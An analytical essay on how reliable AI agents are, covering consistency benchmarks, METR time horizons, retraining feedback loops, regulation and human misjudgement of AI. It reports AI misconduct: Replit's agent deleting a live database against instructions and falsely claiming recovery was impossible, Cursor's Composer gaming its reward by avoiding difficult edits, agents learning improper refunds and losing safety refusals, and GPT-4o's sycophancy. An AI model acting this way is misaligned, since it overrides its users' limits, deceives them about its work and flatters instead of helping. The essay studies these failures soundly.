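Two AI agents can each complete 90% of a company's tasks and still deserve different amounts of trust. If the first has a 90% chance of success on every task, it will complete a given task five times in a row only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If the second always succeeds on 90% of the tasks and always fails on the rest, staff can learn which tasks to keep for themselves.

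Outcome consistency measures this difference. Testers run an agent several times on each task and record *p*, the share of runs that succeed. They then average the following over all the tasks:

outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. The first agent scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64 and the second scores 1. The chance that two runs of the same task end differently is (1 − score) / 2, which is 18% for the first agent and zero for the second. An agent that fails at everything also scores 1, so the score is of little use without the agent's accuracy.

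### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues presented the final version of their reliability study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two sets of tasks. The first, GAIA, has 165 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning. People typically answer more than 90% of them correctly. The second comes from τ-bench, where the agent handles an airline's customer service, talking to a simulated customer, changing bookings and issuing refunds under the airline's rules. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the team used the remaining 26.

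The team measured four dimensions of reliability: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. For consistency, each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. For robustness, a language model rewrote the instructions as a hurried user might write them, with typos and abbreviations. The team also changed date formats and field names, and made the agent's tools fail at random. For predictability, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing. For safety, a language model checked the record of each run for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount.

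Repeated runs can differ even without deliberate randomness. The team set the models' temperature, which controls random variation in their text, to zero wherever it could, but rounding differences on busy servers still changed the results. Reasoning models don't let users set the temperature, so their runs may have involved more randomness than those of the other models.

### Uneven gains

Rabanser and colleagues found small gains in reliability over two years, with moderate improvement on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Two OpenAI models released about four months apart show how much the individual measures vary. Their airline scores are in the team's online results, under *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

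| Measure (higher is better) | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration (1 minus the average gap between confidence and success rate) | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Telling successes from failures (AUC) | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Share of accuracy kept when tools fail | 100% | 100% |
| Share of accuracy kept when instructions are reworded | 87% | 100% |
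| Runs without a broken rule | 95% | 94% |

Outcome consistency barely changed, but the chance that the agent completes the same task twice in a row rose from about 54% with the older model to 74% with the newer one. These figures include a small correction, because five runs make an agent look slightly more consistent than it is. The chance of succeeding twice depends on both accuracy and consistency, and most of the rise came from higher accuracy. A company that needs repeated success would therefore be much better off with the newer model.

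Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which averages results across the two sets of tasks, also supports the progress view more than the study's headline suggests. The four most accurate agents, with accuracies of 75% to 80%, had outcome consistency scores between 0.81 and 0.87. The other eleven scored between 0.55 and 0.80, and the least accurate agent scored the 0.80 because it fails consistently. On GAIA alone, an agent with 12.9% accuracy tied for the best consistency score, according to Princeton's *Benchmark* page.

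More capable agents aren't always more consistent, though. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to attempt a task. Agents also tended to take similar types of action on each attempt at a task, but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit.

GPT-5.5 did much worse on GAIA than on the airline tasks, with 62.8% accuracy according to Princeton's *Agent* page and an outcome consistency of 0.60. These figures imply that after solving a GAIA task once, it would fail on the next attempt about one time in five, compared with about one in fifteen on the airline tasks. The team suggests that the airline's fixed procedures leave an agent fewer ways to go wrong, whereas a GAIA question can lead it anywhere on the web. If that is right, a company should expect newer agents to become dependable first on work with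 a fixed procedure.

Some of the measured improvement in calibration could have come from overconfident agents succeeding more often, without getting any better at judging their own work. For example, an agent that always states 90% confidence has a calibration score of 0.5 when it succeeds on 40% of tasks and 0.9 when it succeeds on 80%. This can't explain all of the improvement, because Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

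Confidence ratings help staff decide which outputs to check if an agent gives lower ratings to the tasks it gets wrong. The AUC in the table measures how well the ratings do this, with 0.5 as chance. GPT-5.5 improved on this measure for the airline tasks. But the most accurate of the 15 agents, at 80.0% across both sets of tasks, had an AUC of only 0.54, so reviewing its least confident answers would find hardly more errors than reviewing answers at random. On GAIA, agents haven't noticeably improved at this, and some of the newest models are worse than earlier ones.

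Across the whole group, the more accurate agents clearly broke rules less often. The least accurate agent broke a rule in about a third of its runs, while the four most accurate did so in 1% to 6%. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

### Faults and reworded instructions

Injected faults did less harm than rewording the instructions. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed, and the remaining agent kept 62%. With reworded instructions, the agents kept between 66% and 100%.

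The two tests aren't equally severe. The team injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to pseudocode in the paper's appendix, the test software then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of success. About nine in ten faults would clear before they reached the agent. The agent would see only about 2% of its calls fail, and in tasks that take 20 calls, it would see at least one failure in roughly a third of them. A booking system that stayed down all morning would be a much harsher test.

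Rewording can also change how hard a task is. One question asked for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a sample rewording asked for the population of Paris, which removes a step. Other rewordings may have dropped a detail and made the task harder, so the losses may not come entirely from sensitivity to style. But typos and abbreviations are part of ordinary work, and an agent that does well only with tidy instructions is less reliable than its test score suggests.

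The changes in format and wording are also mild forms of novelty. An airline agent that handles a new date format may still fail when a volcanic eruption closes half the airports and the usual rebooking rules no longer fit. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only part of what changes in deployment.

### How far the Princeton results reach

The study covers two benchmarks and uses one agent design (the harness around the model) for each. Rabanser and colleagues accept that other designs could produce quite different results. They present the study as a starting point and plan to test commercial designs such as Claude Code.

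The overall reliability score is the equally weighted average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Most agents already score close to 1 on robustness, so a third of the average has little room to rise. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. The narrower range doesn't by itself show that reliability is lagging, because the two scales measure different things. The team calls its choice of measures and weights subjective and advises users to look at the measures that matter for their work.

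An earlier draft understated how consistent agents were because an error in the formula gave zero to any task without a unanimous result. Four successes in five runs scored 0, where the corrected formula gives 0.36. AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper*, the team's summary of that draft, reported modest reliability gains across 14 models. The final version reaches the same conclusion with the formula corrected, newer models added and agents prevented from looking up GAIA's answers.

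Rabanser and colleagues say that users can leave out or reweight any measure that conflicts with their purpose. Consistency, for example, might not be desirable in a brainstorming tool, since one that offers the same ideas every time is of little use.

They also explain why they don't give the probability that an agent will work without failure for a stated period under stated conditions, which is what reliability usually means in engineering. Calculating it requires a clear definition of failure, a known mix of demands and fixed operating conditions. In their view, none of these yet exists for AI agents, which may meet websites, tools and requests that nobody listed in advance. The scores describe behaviour on the tested tasks, so a company can't convert them into a failure rate for its own tasks.

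### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, measures progress by the length of tasks an agent can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which an agent should succeed half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, and agents usually finish several times faster. METR runs each agent six times on more than a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve in which the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the success rate on this curve is 80%.

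In an extended version of the tests, METR (2026) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and it describes the 80% trend as very similar. Agents can therefore do longer tasks than before at the same success rate, as the progress view predicts.

The 80% horizon is much shorter. Mordi reports that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes on METR's older set of tasks. For Claude Opus 4.6, early figures from February 2026 were 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. A company that wanted Opus 4.6 to succeed four times in five would have had to limit it to tasks that take a person about an hour, although its better-known 50% horizon was nearly two working days.

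The curve shows how expensive higher reliability is in these terms. If *t* is the length of a task and *H* is the 50% horizon, the curve has the form:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(H / t)

For Opus 4.5, the two horizons give *b* ≈ 0.58. If the curve kept its shape, the 90% horizon would be about seven minutes and the 99% horizon about seven seconds. Both figures are extrapolations, and the second is hardly meaningful. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. One broken task in a hundred would also account for all the failures that a 99% success rate allows.

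Inconsistent performance explains only part of the gap between the two horizons, although Mordi attributes the gap to it. An agent can also succeed on half of a group of tasks by always solving some and never solving others. METR reports that GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third, and its results varied on the rest. If it had an even chance on each of the varying tasks, its outcome consistency would be about 0.67, and any other odds would make it higher.

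The distinction matters when a task is new. A company that gives an agent the same kinds of task every week can learn which ones the agent always solves, but it has no such record for a task it has never assigned. Even if the agent would always succeed or always fail at the new task, the company doesn't know which, so its best estimate of the chance of success is the agent's average success rate on tasks of that length.

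When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results in May 2026, it warned that horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons took people eight hours or less, according to METR (2026). When an agent succeeds on nearly all of them, too few hard tasks remain to show where its success rate falls, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of statistical model. Correcting one modelling mistake in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, METR (2026) reports. As of the May update, METR had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, two of the newest models in the Princeton study.

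METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when they are scored on the quality of the whole piece of work. Its time estimates come from people who are new to each task, so an experienced employee might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

### When one failure outweighs the rest

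A misspelt file name and a destroyed database each count as one failed task in a success rate or a time horizon. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an AI agent from the coding company Replit. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, although he had told it not to make changes, according to *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025).

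SFist (2025) reports that the agent also fabricated reports and user data, and told Lemkin that recovery was impossible. This was false, as The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, including the database. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried it anyway and got his data back. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data permanently.

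Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion, called it "unacceptable" and said the company had backups, according to California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*. Many of the other details come from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. In one, the agent wrote that it had "panicked", but a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an error whatever caused it. A single incident doesn't show how often such deletions happen.

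A lower failure rate can be a poor reason to prefer an agent. Suppose, with invented figures, that agent A fails on 10% of tasks and each failure costs $20 to fix. Agent B fails on only 2%, usually at the same cost, but once in 10,000 tasks it destroys data worth $100,000. Over 10,000 tasks, A's failures cost $20,000 and B's cost about $104,000. In a trial of 500 tasks, there is a 95% chance that B's expensive failure won't occur, in which case B would look far better. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes it as common for most of an agent's failures to be harmless and a few to be catastrophic.

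Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score for this reason, and calculate it separately:

safety = 1 − (share of runs that break a rule × average severity)

Each violation has a severity of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in 6.4% of its airline runs, with an average severity of 0.6, so its safety score was 0.96. That score is little reassurance to a firm that might lose its customer records, because the scale counts a deleted database as only four times as bad as a minor mistake. Such a firm would need to give severe violations much more weight, based on its own costs.

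It would also need more runs. Each agent made about 130 standard runs on the airline tasks. Even if all of them had been independent and free of serious violations, the true rate of serious violations could still have been 2%. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence would take about 30,000 such runs.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the weakness in Replit's agent could have been found beforehand by testing for severe errors and checking whether the agent still obeys a ban on deletion when the ban is reworded. That is plausible, but only if the testers had given the agent a database to delete. A company can also limit the damage without predicting the failure. Masad said the agent was working "in development" when it deleted data from the live database. Without access to live data, it couldn't have caused this loss, even if it ignored its instructions.

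## Systems that go on learning or are updated after deployment

A company might accept an agent that fails on unfamiliar tasks if it expected the agent to learn from each failure. Some systems adapt while in use, and developers retrain others on recent cases. Either way, the system learns from whatever cases it encounters, the feedback on them, and data that its own decisions have altered. None of these is sure to correct the system's weaknesses, and each can create new ones.

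### How often rare cases come up

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases a day and one case in 10,000 involves a particular unusual problem. That problem comes up about once every ten days, so it takes nearly three years to collect 100 examples. A type of case that makes up a fifth of the work provides 100 examples in half a day. Most of what the system learns from daily use will therefore concern cases it already handles well.

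A vendor with enough customers can get around this. The code editor Cursor has a model called Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit and learns from whether people accept or reject its suggestions. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million situation comes up about 400 times a day, which supports the progress view. However, Tab shows a suggestion only when the model is confident enough, and it can't learn from people's reactions to suggestions it doesn't show. If the model is less confident in unfamiliar code, it will get less feedback on the situations it most needs to learn from.

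Some changes are also so sudden that no amount of past data helps. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* gives the example of a drug safety alert that makes an established treatment inadvisable. Engineers can rewrite a hand-written rule, but a system that learned from years of prescriptions has no examples of the new practice and may keep recommending the old one.

### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

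The agent that IBM found approving refunds against company policy had plenty of feedback, but it came from customers' reviews, which measure satisfaction, not compliance. The case is poorly documented. Știrile ProTV, relaying CNBC's report, doesn't name the company, give a date or sum of money, or explain how IBM established that the reviews led the agent to approve the refunds.

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) produced much the same behaviour in a simulation. Their customer-service agent kept a memory of past conversations and the ratings that followed, while its underlying language model stayed the same. They ran 100 rounds of conversation and tested the agent on ten queries after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it abruptly got worse, so a company that tested it at round 50 would have had little warning. According to the logs,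 the agent had recently refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating, and had then begun to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

In a larger test, the researchers wrote 40 short histories of past successes in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, and gave each one, with a new request, to seven language models. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose an action that had succeeded in the past but now harmed the user or the business. Without the histories, no model chose the harmful action. One medical agent, whose history was of routine cases, offered a user with a gunshot wound only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply.

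Shao and colleagues wrote the histories to encourage this behaviour, so the 60% is not an estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use. Telling the models to treat memories as references and to decide independently reduced the average rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. *ANCHOR* (2026), which proposes using a separate language model to supervise agents of this kind, attributes the problem to the same tendency to reuse whatever worked before.

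Cursor's engineers met similar problems in a product already in use. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how they retrain Composer, a coding agent, on users' reactions and release a new version as often as every five hours. At first they discarded any example in which Composer sent an invalid command to one of its tools. Training therefore penalised failed tasks but not broken commands, and Composer learned to send broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. Both faults led the agent to avoid difficult tasks, which were the ones it most needed to learn from.

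Cursor's updates nevertheless seem to have helped overall. In a live comparison, users of the retrained Composer 1.5 sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, 2.28% more of its edits stayed in their code, and it responded 10.3% faster. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error. An agent could also improve the figure for surviving edits by avoiding difficult ones, so that figure is hard to interpret alone.

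Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with. In a simulation, an agent that exploits the reward gets a higher score, but people who are trying to finish their work will notice and complain. This argument is persuasive for code, because a programmer can often see within the hour whether an edit works. It is less persuasive where people like the wrong answer, since few customers, for example, complain about a refund they weren't entitled to.

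In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the main models behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. Most tests gave good results, and the small group of users who tried the model in advance liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update. It began withdrawing the update four days after the rollout started.

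OpenAI's account doesn't include a figure for how much more flattering the model became. It is still strong evidence that retraining on feedback can make a widely used product worse, because the company had clear commercial reasons to keep an update that users liked.

### Predictions that change the data

A system can learn the wrong thing from accurate feedback if its predictions affect what happens next. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond to a warning with fluids and hydrocortisone. If the treatment works, the blood pressure never falls, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

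Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 patients each have a 40% risk without treatment, and treatment prevents three cases in four. The model warns about all 100, the doctors treat them, and ten have the problem instead of 40. The model now appears to overstate the risk fourfold. Developers who retrain it on these records get a model that puts the risk at 10%. The doctors then leave similar patients untreated, and 40 in every 100 have the problem. The next retraining restores the 40% estimate and the cycle starts again. In general:

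next predicted risk = untreated risk × (1 − share treated × share of cases that treatment prevents)

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) calls it "naive model replacement" when developers replace a model with a new one trained as though the old one had never influenced anyone.

The cycle can end if the doctors respond more gradually. If the share of patients they treat equals the predicted risk, successive models predict a risk of 40%, 28%, 32% and 31%, and then stay near 31%. Earlier research had shown that retraining stabilises in this way when the model has little influence on the data. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, argues that it can also stabilise when the model has a strong influence, if the outcome depends at least slightly on something the model doesn't affect.

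A stable estimate can still be the wrong one for deciding whether to treat a patient. In the example, 31% is the risk among patients whose doctors already act on the model's warnings, but the doctor needs to know the untreated risk, which is 40%. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) therefore argues that safe updating requires recent data from patients whose doctors don't see the score. These patients miss any benefit the score provides. Developers could instead model the effect of each treatment, but hospitals often don't record which treatments a score prompted. Scotland's score for the risk of emergency admission has a similar problem. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* points out that family doctors could already see the third version while researchers were developing the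 fourth, so the newer data may reflect what doctors did in response to the older score.

Predictions can also bring about the outcomes they describe. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will die. If a high score persuades doctors to withhold treatment, more of those patients die and the model looks accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can keep its measured accuracy after deployment while harming patients, and that getting worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping. A hospital that monitors only the AUC, which measures this separation, could therefore keep a harmful model or withdraw a useful one.

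### Losing old skills

Training on new cases can also make a system worse at tasks it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A neural network uses the same adjustable values for many skills, and training on new examples changes those values to reduce the error on those examples alone. If none of the new examples require an old skill, that skill can get worse without raising the measured error.

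Skills for rare situations are especially easy to lose, because a batch of recent cases may contain no such situation. Shao and colleagues tested an agent that operates a computer and trains itself on tasks based on its recent failures. After this training, it carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused and clicked on phishing sites that it had previously avoided. Language models that trained on coding problems they had set themselves also became less safe, although the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. This decline was gradual, unlike the refund agent's sudden change. Additional safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. These were research models, mostly much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the loss may differ in size in commercial models.

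Developers can reduce forgetting by keeping old examples in the training data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to maintain medical models, describes research on feedback loops, where retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. But a full history also preserves outdated practice, such as prescriptions written before a safety alert.

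The same review reports a simulation of sepsis prediction during COVID-19, in which retrained models did better than ones left unchanged. It also describes a model for predicting deaths in hospital that kept more of its accuracy at new hospitals after further training on local data. These results are good reasons to retrain models when the patients change. However, *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that researchers have mostly tested such methods on research databases. In a working hospital, doctors act on the predictions, and their actions affect the data collected afterwards.

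### When the vendor replaces the model

A system that doesn't learn in use can still change, because the vendor can replace the underlying model. Suppose the old model got 80 of a buyer's 100 test cases right and the new one gets 85. The new model may have fixed five errors and made no new ones. It may also have fixed all 20 errors and failed on 15 cases that the old model got right. The overall score is the same, but the second result would be worse for a buyer that had stopped checking cases like those 15.

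The Princeton tests show that a new version of a model can improve in some ways and not in others. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5 was much more accurate and better calibrated than GPT-5.2, but it broke rules about as often. A company that used GPT-5.2's confidence ratings to decide which answers to check would have to choose a new cutoff for GPT-5.5.

Buyers also need to know when a system has changed. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch. It didn't announce the one that made the model more flattering, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that it had put too little in its release notes. Between 24 and 29 April 2025, a regular user could have used the old model, the new one, the new one with revised instructions, and then the old one again. OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates. Announcements are less useful when a vendor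 releases versions as quickly as Cursor can, since a buyer who spent a week testing Composer might see more than 30 versions.

A retrained model needs checking even when it is meant to match the original. The developers of Scotland's admission score couldn't take their trained model out of the secure environment that held the patient data, so they retrained it elsewhere. They couldn't reproduce the process exactly because the software and the split of the data differed. Before the score went into use, they compared the new model's AUC and calibration with the original results. A buyer can make the same comparison after a vendor's update if it has kept its old test cases and results.

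### Rules for systems that change

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Their developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any loops that remain. The article also requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout their life, which should also cover accuracy lost through forgetting.

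These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that handles refunds would probably fall outside the high-risk categories.

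The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices get approval for some changes in advance. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, a manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application. The plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. For example, a company could retrain a model on data from additional hospitals and release it only if it passes the agreed tests.

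This suits planned retraining better than a system that adapts after every case, because the manufacturer has to describe the changes beforehand. It also makes the choice of tests very important. If the plan requires testing only average accuracy, an update that is worse at recognising a rare illness could pass.

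## How managers and users form beliefs about AI reliability

Most organisations try a system out before they rely on it, but a short pilot reveals little about novel cases. Suppose again that 2% of a system's cases are novel and that it fails on 30% of them. Any one case then has a 0.6% chance of being a novel failure (0.02 × 0.3), and for a pilot of *n* cases:

chance of seeing no novel failure = (1 − 0.006)ⁿ

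A pilot of 50 cases has a 74% chance of containing no novel failure. About half of such pilots would contain no novel cases. The company would need about 500 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one novel failure. Even 500 wouldn't help if novel cases come in bunches and the pilot misses them, as a pilot in March would miss the holiday labels.

These pilots are accurate on average, but individual pilots rarely are. If the true rate of novel failures is 0.6% and 100 companies each run a 50-case pilot, about 74 will see no such failures and could conclude that they needn't worry. The other 26 will see at least one, which suggests a rate of 2% or more. If those 26 reject the system, most of the companies that adopt it will be ones whose pilots underestimated its failure rate.

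When managers judge an AI system by watching its results, they are making what psychologists call decisions from experience. In experiments with gambles, people who learn the odds this way tend to choose as if rare outcomes were less likely than they are, partly because small samples often don't contain any. People who are told the odds tend to give rare outcomes too much weight. The same manager might therefore ignore the risk of failures in novel situations after a pilot without any, but worry too much about them after reading a failure rate in a report. Managers are in a harder position than the gamblers because they can't be sure that next year's mix of cases will be the same.

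### Judging a system by what people find hard

A manager also has to guess how a system will do on tasks the pilot didn't include. With people, the difficulty of a task is a good guide. Suppose a strong student gets 95% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 10%. A teacher who thinks a new student is equally likely to be either should raise the probability that the student is strong to about 86% after one correct answer to a hard question, or lower it to 20% after one wrong answer to an easy question.

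| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Right answer to a hard question | 86% |
| Right answer to an easy question | 54% |
| Wrong answer to a hard question | 31% |
| Wrong answer to an easy question | 20% |

When people judge another person's ability, the most informative results are a success on a hard question and a failure on an easy one. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue that people apply the same reasoning to AI systems, for which it can be wrong, and call this human projection.

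They tested it with 414 multiple-choice questions from an international school mathematics test, and measured each question's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, a model from 2023, got 82% of the questions right, and did about as well on the hard questions as on the easy ones. The researchers then asked 911 people to estimate its chance of answering various questions correctly, with a bonus for accurate estimates. The average estimate, 80%, was almost exactly right. But people put the chance at around 90% for the easiest questions and 65% for the hardest, so they overestimated the model on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones.

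Participants could also revise an estimate after seeing whether ChatGPT had answered one other question correctly. According to the study's regression results, a success on a question that 87% of people fail raised their estimates by about 13 percentage points more than a success on one that 7% fail. A failure on an easy question lowered them by about five points more than a failure on a hard one. Relying on difficulty was misleading in this case, though reasonable for somebody who knew nothing about the model.

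This matters in novel situations that look easy to people. A manager who judged the drinks factory's software by human standards would have expected it to handle the holiday labels. Such mismatches persist in newer models. People found the altered riddles easier than the originals, but most of the language models did worse on them. Dreyfuss and Raux didn't test novel situations, however, because their questions came from ordinary school mathematics.

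Longer experience doesn't always correct the mistake. In another of their experiments, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics question to a human or an AI, and saw after each choice whether it had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both easy and hard questions, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on questions that were easy for people and 23% of the time on hard ones. At the end, participants chose who would answer ten questions of each type.

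In an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants chose whether to use humans or an AI for easy and hard questions. The best choice was to use humans for the easy questions and the AI for the hard ones, which would produce an average of 14.4 correct answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using the AI for everything and 10.1 for using humans for everything. When the AI had a name and typed its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants used it for everything, compared with 15% when the same AI was presented as a "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux had picked the success rates to make over-use likely, so the 34% isn't an estimate of how common over-use is in companies.

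Projection can also make people give up on a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about pregnancy and child-rearing. The mistakes were equally useless, but some were stranger than others. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install one is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost 75% more trust in the chatbot, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to it, compared with 49% of the others. Only 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second went on to use it, or about six and 15 people, so the evidence on actual use is weak.

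Most of Dewey's answers were highly useful, so these parents probably judged it too harshly. They also reacted most strongly to mistakes that are easy to catch. A parent who asks about car seats will notice at once if the answer is about baby food, but may not notice a plausible wrong answer about car seats, which could do real harm.

### Guessing one ability from another

Users often try a model on a few questions and then decide what else to use it for. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of people generalising in this way, using questions from 79 tasks ranging from law to arithmetic. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most random pairs of questions,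 people saw no connection and didn't change their estimate.

When people do generalise from a model's successes, they can get more wrong answers from a better model. Suppose model A can answer only arithmetic questions, while model B can answer questions on arithmetic and advanced calculus but not on simpler calculus. A user has 100 questions of each type. If the user judges A correctly, they give it only the arithmetic questions, and every answer is right. If they see B do well on advanced calculus and assume it can also do simpler calculus, they give it all 300 questions, and a third of the answers are wrong.

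To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored how well people's expectations matched the answers of eight models. For each question, with *y* = 1 if the model was right and 0 if it was wrong, and *b* as the belief that it would be right:

score = *y* × *b* + α × (1 − *y*) × (1 − *b*)

The weight α is how much worse it is to use a wrong answer than to miss a right one. If the two are equally bad, a user should rely on the model whenever *b* is above 50%. If α = 99, the user should rely on it only when *b* is above 99%. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, GPT-4 had the best score at the 50% threshold, 0.569, and the worst at the 99% threshold, 0.379. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences.

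That conclusion rests on small differences. The best score for the cautious user was 0.392, for Alpaca, a much weaker model. The cautious user's score depends almost entirely on questions the model got wrong, so both scores mean that people gave those wrong answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. The researchers also used a small language model, trained on the survey answers, to predict what people would believe about these eight models, rather than asking them. The result shows that expectations were inaccurate for strong and weak models alike, but it's weak evidence that they were worse for strong ones.

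People may also expect an AI to be about equally good at everything. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, participants estimated their own score and that of an AI or human partner. Two-thirds then saw the actual scores. The researchers had matched the AI partners to the human ones so that both were about equally accurate on each topic.

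Without feedback, people expected an AI partner to beat them by 3.0 points out of 12, compared with 0.8 for a human partner. With feedback, they corrected much of this within four to six sets, but improved slowly after that. In the last set, they still rated the more accurate AI partners about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate humans.

Participants also expected an AI's scores on different topics to be much more correlated than a person's, even after seeing that they weren't. When a weak AI did badly, they lowered their estimates by similar amounts for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates were already too low. They noticed some of the AI's strengths and weaknesses, but not how large they were. A company that generalised in this way would trust a system on a weak topic because it does well on others, and would fail to use it on strong topics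 after seeing it fail elsewhere.

The study's design may exaggerate the error. Kelly and colleagues chose a separate language model for each topic to match the human scores, so the "AI" was several systems. A single model's abilities might be more closely correlated across topics, in which case people's expectations would be less mistaken in ordinary use.

All three studies used models that are now old, and people have since had years of practice with chatbots, but it isn't clear that practice helps. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make choices about risk, waiting, sharing and strategy, and then to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. People also expected the model to choose much as they had themselves. The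 study found no evidence that experienced users predicted its choices better. These problems had no right answers, but a similar misjudgement could matter to a firm that lets an AI agent decide the size of refunds.

### Misjudging how much a tool helps

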